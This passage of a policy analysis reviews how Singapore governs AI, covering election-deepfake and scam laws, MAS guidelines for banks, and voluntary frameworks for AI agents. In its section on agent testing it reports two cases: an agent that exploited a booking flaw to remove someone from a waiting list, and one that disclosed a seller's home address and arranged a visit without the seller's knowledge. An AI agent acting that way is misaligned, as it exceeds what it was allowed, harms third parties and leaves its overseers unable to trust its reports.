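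Some of the wider expectations could survive in a national ethics framework, which the law requires the science minister to issue. The law only encourages companies to follow the framework, but state bodies must comply when they use AI to govern or provide public services. Agencies that run high-risk systems, or other systems that significantly affect human rights, must also write and publish an impact assessment, leaving out secrets and personal data. This is a stronger duty than South Korea's, under which private operators only have to try to assess impact, but it applies to the government itself, which will also decide how much of each assessment is secret.

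## Singapore makes single rules binding without a general AI law, 2018 to 2026

Singapore has no general AI law, and therefore no list of high-risk AI systems like the one companies can check in Vietnam. Its Parliament has passed narrow statutes against particular harms, while most official advice on testing and supervising AI remains voluntary. Voluntary principles have come closest to binding rules in finance, where the central bank published its first principles in 2018 and issued detailed guidelines in 2026.

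### When the government says it will legislate

In July 2026 the member of parliament Alex Yeo asked what level of risk would lead the government to regulate a use of AI, and whether it would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as those about jobs. MDDI, the digital ministry, replied that the need for regulation depends on how a company deploys a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures are effective against it. The government therefore relies first on existing law, and promises to act where that law is inadequate "and a suitable response can be designed". Sector-specific guidelines complement the law and help regulators decide what to do later.

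Under the condition about a suitable response, the government could agree that a harm is serious and that no law covers it, and still wait because nobody has worked out a good rule. The ministry named no risk threshold and did not answer the question about human oversight.

As one example of existing law, the ministry said that employers who use AI must still follow the Workplace Fairness Act, but the Act takes effect only at the end of 2027. Even then, an applicant will have to suspect discrimination before suing, and the ministry did not suggest that employers would have to disclose when software had rejected someone.

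Other members asked similar questions. In May, Sylvia Lim had asked how the ministry would keep people accountable for AI agents when no rule required companies to disclose them. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applied to companies whose agents act without human review, and whether the ministry would make any requirements mandatory where the consequences could be serious. MDDI (2026) described its voluntary framework and referred him to the July answer. Lim belongs to the opposition, while Yeo and Cai belong to the ruling party, so members of both have shown interest in binding rules.

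### Statutes against fakes and scams

Parliament legislated on AI content most clearly in the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act of 2024. During an election, the Act bans online advertising that uses digital tools to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did. Officials can order people and platforms to take it down. A social media company that defies an order faces a fine of up to 1 million Singapore dollars, while an individual faces a fine of up to 1,000 dollars, up to a year in prison, or both.

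In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, the legal scholar Lim How Khang notes that Parliament passed the bill in about five weeks. South Korea's lawmakers needed more than four years to pass their general Act. This comparison somewhat favours Singapore, because a ban on one kind of fake is much easier to draft than a law for every industry. Singapore's government also had a deadline, because a general election was due by November 2025.

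The Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 is broader and applies whether or not anyone used AI. Police and other officials can order an online service to remove material or block an account that they suspect is being used for a crime, and they can act early against suspected scams. They can also direct a large platform to take preventive measures. The authorities issued the first such directive to Meta in September 2025 over impersonation scams, and had issued three more by early 2026, to Meta, Apple and Google, according to Lim. A company that ignores a directive can face a fine of up to 1 million dollars, plus up to 100,000 dollars for each further day after conviction.

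In November 2025 Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act. It provides for a commission that victims of listed online harms, including realistic fakes of a person, can turn to. The commission can order whoever posted the material, or the platform, to remove it, and defying an order is an offence. Victims can also sue. Someone whose photograph Grok had altered would get more practical help from this Act than from South Korea's labelling rule or Japan's requests to companies.

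All three statutes deal with harmful content or activity after somebody notices it, or set rules for how platforms prevent more of it. None requires companies to test AI systems before release, assess their risks, let a person overrule them or explain their decisions. Nor do the statutes require general labelling of AI output, reports of AI accidents or safety measures by developers of frontier models. These are the main subjects of Singapore's voluntary frameworks, so Parliament has mostly legislated on matters that those frameworks barely covered. The election ban makes one voluntary expectation binding, that AI should not deceive people, but only for depictions of candidates and for a few weeks at a time.

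### From fourteen principles to a draft for banks

In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. They asked financial firms, among other things, to explain on request which data had influenced a decision about a customer, and to give customers a way to appeal. They did not specify how firms should check that their software met these standards.

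MAS then worked with the industry on the details. Their joint project, MindForge, published a risk framework for generative AI in November 2023. In 2024 MAS reviewed how major banks were using and controlling AI, and the review informed the draft guidelines MAS published on 13 November 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS set out principles, looked at what banks did with them and only then drafted more exact guidelines, which fits the government's argument for starting with soft law.

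Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes how the draft was meant to work. A bank's board and senior managers would take responsibility for AI risk. The bank would list every use of AI and rate each one by how much damage a failure would do, how complex the system is, and how far the bank relies on it without human checks. The ratings would determine how strictly the bank had to control the system, from design to retirement. The controls would cover data, explanation, human oversight, testing, security, and records that let an outsider understand how the bank built the system.

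Suppose a bank uses one AI system to decide on loans and another to summarise research papers. A faulty loan decision hurts a customer directly, and if no officer checks the decisions, the bank relies heavily on the system. The bank would have to test the loan system thoroughly and be able to explain its results. Basic policies might be enough for the summaries, provided they weren't built into a business process.

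The draft put these expectations on the bank, even when another company had built the software. If the supplier disclosed too little, the bank would have to compensate with its own tests. South Korea's ministry did roughly the opposite, leaving hospitals and employers that use AI out of the main duties. Singapore's approach makes more sense for customers, since the bank is the company that turns them down.

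### What the industry wanted changed

Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* found the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected that firms would need a major effort to comply. ASIFMA (2026), an association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms, supported the general approach but objected to much of the detail.

Some of ASIFMA's objections were good. MAS had proposed a dedicated AI committee for firms with substantial AI risk, and ASIFMA replied that most firms already had risk committees that could do the job. The American experience with equal opportunity offices gives a regulator little reason to insist on another committee. ASIFMA also argued that a model's complexity is a poor measure of its danger. A simple model that sets the terms of a customer's loan can do more harm than a sophisticated one that sorts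 internal documents.

ASIFMA's request to shorten the inventory was less convincing. Its members feared that fully recording every AI tool would be an immense burden and discourage them from adopting new ones, so it wanted complete entries only for higher-risk uses and a few details for the rest. This would save work, but each bank would decide which of its uses were higher-risk, much as New York's employers decided whether the hiring law covered them. With a complete inventory, an inspector can at least pick a tool the bank considers harmless and ask why.

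ASIFMA also asked MAS to limit the guidelines to AI that a firm buys, and to exclude AI that a supplier uses while providing another service. It doubted that every system could have a "kill switch" for immediate shutdown, and suggested alternatives such as slowing a system down or sending its work elsewhere. It did not oppose the draft's single 12-month transition period, provided that MAS supplied checklists and templates, but asked MAS to consider a longer or phased one.

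### The guidelines of October 2026

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms may introduce them in two stages. Digital Policy Alert describes each stage.

| | Draft of November 2025 | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by the board, and systems for managing AI risk | 12 months after issue | From 7 October 2027 |
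| Controls over an AI system's life, and staff and technology to run them | 12 months after issue | By 7 October 2028 |
| AI from other companies | Firm remains accountable | Firm remains accountable, including for AI that others operate |

The industry got the phased timetable it wanted, but apparently not the narrower scope. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), a firm is accountable for AI used in the services it delivers, even if another company developed, operated or provided it. That seems to include at least some of the suppliers' own AI that ASIFMA wanted to exclude. MAS also kept the principle that firms should match their measures to the risk, which it said had "strong support" from respondents.

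The timetable makes practical sense, because a bank can't test systems it hasn't found. But it also puts paperwork before the controls a customer would notice. In the year from October 2027, a bank could meet expectations with a responsible board, a set of policies and a method for assessing risk. The full controls on testing, explanation and human oversight would apply only after that year, a decade after MAS first asked firms to explain decisions and hear appeals.

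Firms can start from a toolkit that MAS published on 20 March 2026 and that a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies helped write. Its handbook turns the guidelines into 17 recommendations, each with suggested practices, which should help smaller firms in particular. There is some risk that the handbook will also come to define adequate conduct. MAS inspectors could then accept a bank's policies without checking whether they work, as many American judges did with employers' policies.

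### What happens to a bank that ignores a guideline

MAS guidelines are not legally binding. Breaching one is not an offence and carries no fine, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. Hogan Lovells expects AI to become part of MAS's routine inspections and industry-wide reviews of practice.

MAS can impose costly restrictions on a bank whose controls it no longer trusts. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, had repeated failures of its digital services, and in November 2023 MAS barred it from acquiring new businesses for six months and made it pause non-essential IT changes. MAS had already made the bank hold extra capital. These measures followed service failures, not a breach of guidelines, but a bank that ignored the AI guidelines and then wrongly rejected thousands of loans would have a weak case for leniency.

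MAS can also issue notices, which do bind firms. It already has guidelines and notices on technology risk, so it could move a few of its AI expectations into a notice without a new Act of Parliament. Fines for breaking its binding rules can be large. Lim reports that in July 2025 nine financial institutions paid a total of 27.45 million dollars over their controls against money laundering.

This resembles the leverage behind Japanese administrative guidance, because in both cases the agency that makes the request also controls the firm's licence. But a Singaporean bank is better placed than Taiji Sato was with his cargo of petrol, because the guidelines are public, are the same for every bank, and went through a consultation in which the industry could object. Their weakness is that customers cannot enforce them. Someone turned down by a bank's software can complain to the bank or the regulator,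 but the guidelines give them no right to an answer.

### Health products and public contracts

Other regulators have different ways to get developers to adopt voluntary safeguards. The Health Sciences Authority, which regulates medical products, runs a trial scheme for AI medical software that selected public hospitals and clinics develop. According to Lim, these institutions can skip licensing and registration only if they keep clinicians in charge, attest to the quality of their systems and notify the authority before using the software. The scheme covers far fewer developers than the health ministry's voluntary AI guidelines, which MDDI says have been updated.

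Lim also expects contracts to turn voluntary frameworks into requirements. A company may insist that its suppliers test their AI, an insurer may ask for evidence before it covers a system, and the government can make its own testing tools part of how it buys and deploys software. A supplier that wants public contracts would then have to use a test that is officially voluntary. The pressure would be weaker on a company that sells a cheap chatbot directly to the public, because it would have no large customer or insurer making such demands.

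### Rules for agents, without force

Most companies outside finance and health have only voluntary guidance. The government released a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. In its May reply to Parliament, MDDI said that companies should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. They should set points at which the agent must stop for approval, and tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which data it can access.

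For example, a travel company could let its AI agent compare flights but require the customer to approve the payment. This guidance is more precise than the advice on human involvement in Singapore's earlier framework, which let the company decide how much supervision a system needed. The company still decides what counts as high-stakes, and if customers dislike the approval step, it can remove it without penalty.

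On 14 October 2026 the media and technology regulator, IMDA, added a guide to testing AI agents. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports examples that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave of what can go wrong. One agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Another, while handling an online sale, gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

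Neither failure would necessarily show up in an agent's final answer. The first agent could have reported only that it had booked a place at the gym. The guide therefore tells companies to examine everything the agent does during a task. They first identify the risks and design tests for them, then analyse the results and the logs of the agent's actions, and afterwards keep monitoring and retesting the agent. Earlier Singaporean tools mostly measured outputs, such as whether a model treated groups of people equally.

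The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the government's test kit, launched a scheme on the same day to accredit companies that test AI for others. The first five are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation examines each company's technical ability, operations and finances, and accredits it for one year and for particular kinds of test. Businesses can now find an accredited tester, whereas employers in New York who needed a bias audit could not be sure of finding a tester that had been checked. But New York required the audit, while a company in Singapore can decline to hire a tester or keep the results private.

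### How many companies follow the guidance

Very little is known about this. The published numbers mostly count companies that helped write the guidance, such as the 24 in the finance consortium and the more than 20 that IMDA consulted on agent testing. These companies are probably more careful than average, and they had a say in its recommendations. There appears to be no official count of companies that follow the framework for agents, and the accreditation scheme is too new to have produced useful figures.

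The finance guidelines may eventually produce better evidence. Once banks have inventories, MAS will be able to see how many AI systems they run and how the banks rated them, and it could publish totals without naming individual banks. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is also developing a register of which AI agents each public body uses and which official is responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). No such register exists for private companies.

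### The latest official statements

Ministers became more open to regulation in the autumn of 2026. On 17 September the digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI to civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations give people the confidence to board a plane. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, quotes her as writing that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". Teo added that safeguards for advanced AI needed more research and testing, which would take time. Her examples of current work were all voluntary tools or research, whereas aviation rules are mostly compulsory.

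On 6 October, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI as systems become more autonomous. CNA also reported that Singapore's government agencies had so far recorded no cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent. Teo's statement is more specific than the July reply, which included a promise to act wherever existing measures proved inadequate but did not single out high-risk uses for stronger safeguards. The government was still only studying these safeguards, though, and they could be guidelines rather than laws.

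The government was more cautious in Parliament on 4 November. Tin Pei Ling, another member of the ruling party, proposed a national registry where businesses could check who an agent belongs to and what it may do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim and listed projects already under way. MAS is working with banks and AI companies on a system that verifies an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keeps a record that auditors can read. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. Lau said the government would build on emerging standards and then assess whether a registry was needed.

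"Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she told Parliament, promising that someone always would. The finance guidelines already make a bank responsible for its AI. A customer dealing with an online shop's agent would have to rely on ordinary consumer and contract law. Tan reports that MAS plans to consult firms again in 2027 on whether they need further guidance about agents. Finance will therefore probably get detailed rules on agents first as well.

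### Is it reasonable to wait?

South Korea and Vietnam provide some of the best arguments for Singapore's approach, since both put their laws into effect before all the detailed rules were ready. Singapore avoided this problem by not legislating before it knew what it wanted. MDDI is right that agents and the safeguards for them are still changing, and a detailed law from 2024 would have barely covered them.

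Lim adds that a small country cannot change how foreign companies build frontier models by passing its own law, and that international firms value predictable rules when they choose where to set up. He also thinks Singapore can wait because it enforces the laws it has and can pass new ones quickly. The first point is the weakest. A small country can still require reports, tests or a local contact from companies that sell there, as South Korea does, and a voluntary framework has even less influence on a foreign laboratory than a law does.

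Speed is a better argument, but the government can act quickly only on problems it notices. Lim observes that the system moves fastest on the harms most visible to citizens, such as scams and election fakes. A deepfake of a minister is on the evening news within hours, but someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program usually never finds out, so no public anger builds up to prompt a quick bill. Yeo's question about automated employment decisions concerned this kind of harm, and it was the one the ministry left unanswered.

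Some risks also have no obvious regulator. Singapore mostly supervises AI where it is used, such as in a bank or a clinic. Lim warns that this works badly for a failure in the underlying model, or for an attack launched from abroad with an AI system that no company in Singapore deployed. The government has set up taskforces to strengthen defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, one for finance in July 2026 and one for telecommunications and media in October. These may well help the companies under attack, but they place no duty on the developer of the model used in the attack.

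The government's case for waiting is that it needs to learn more first, but outside finance it has few reliable ways to do so. A company whose AI agent gives away a home address has no general duty to tell anyone. The ministry will hear about such failures from the press, victims, or companies that choose to disclose them, and these cases will not be a representative sample. A duty to report serious incidents would cost companies fairly little and would not require the government to decide yet which safeguards work best. It would also give some substance to the promise to act when existing measures prove inadequate, because officials would be more likely to find out.

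### The seven provisions in Singapore

The table gives the strongest rule or guidance for each provision. "Supervision" means that MAS can consider a firm's conduct when judging its risk, but cannot fine the firm for breaching the guideline itself.

| Provision | Whom it binds or addresses | What they must or should do | How exactly | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and labelling | Publishers of online election advertising; voluntary for companies that use agents | Publish no realistic fakes of candidates; tell users about agents | Fairly exact ban; companies choose how to inform users | Criminal penalties for election fakes; otherwise nothing |
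| Risk assessment | Financial institutions | Identify their AI and assess its risks | Factors to consider, but the firm makes the judgement | Supervision from October 2027 |
| Human oversight | Financial institutions; voluntary for companies that use agents | Oversee AI in proportion to risk; approve an agent's high-stakes actions | No measure of adequate oversight | Supervision from October 2028; otherwise nothing |
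| Testing | Financial institutions; voluntary for others | Test in proportion to risk; others can use the official guides or an accredited tester | Methods, but no general pass mark | Supervision from October 2028; otherwise nothing |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary for companies that use generative AI | Report incidents | No general deadline | Nothing specific to AI |
| Frontier models | Nobody | Nothing specific to the model | No threshold | Nothing |
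| Explanation and redress | Financial institutions; voluntary for others | Explain decisions as far as the risk requires | The firm decides how much to explain | Supervision from October 2028; otherwise nothing |

The outcome for labelling is split, because Parliament banned one kind of deceptive content outright and left the rest to companies. Risk assessment, human oversight, testing and explanation are kept. The earlier frameworks still apply to most companies, while financial companies have a more demanding text. Calling these commitments strengthened in finance would stretch the definition used for the other countries, since no law attaches a consequence to a breach, though the difference may matter little to a bank's compliance officer. Incident reporting is also kept and remains voluntary. There was little to keep for frontier models, because Singapore's own texts had never set danger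 thresholds.
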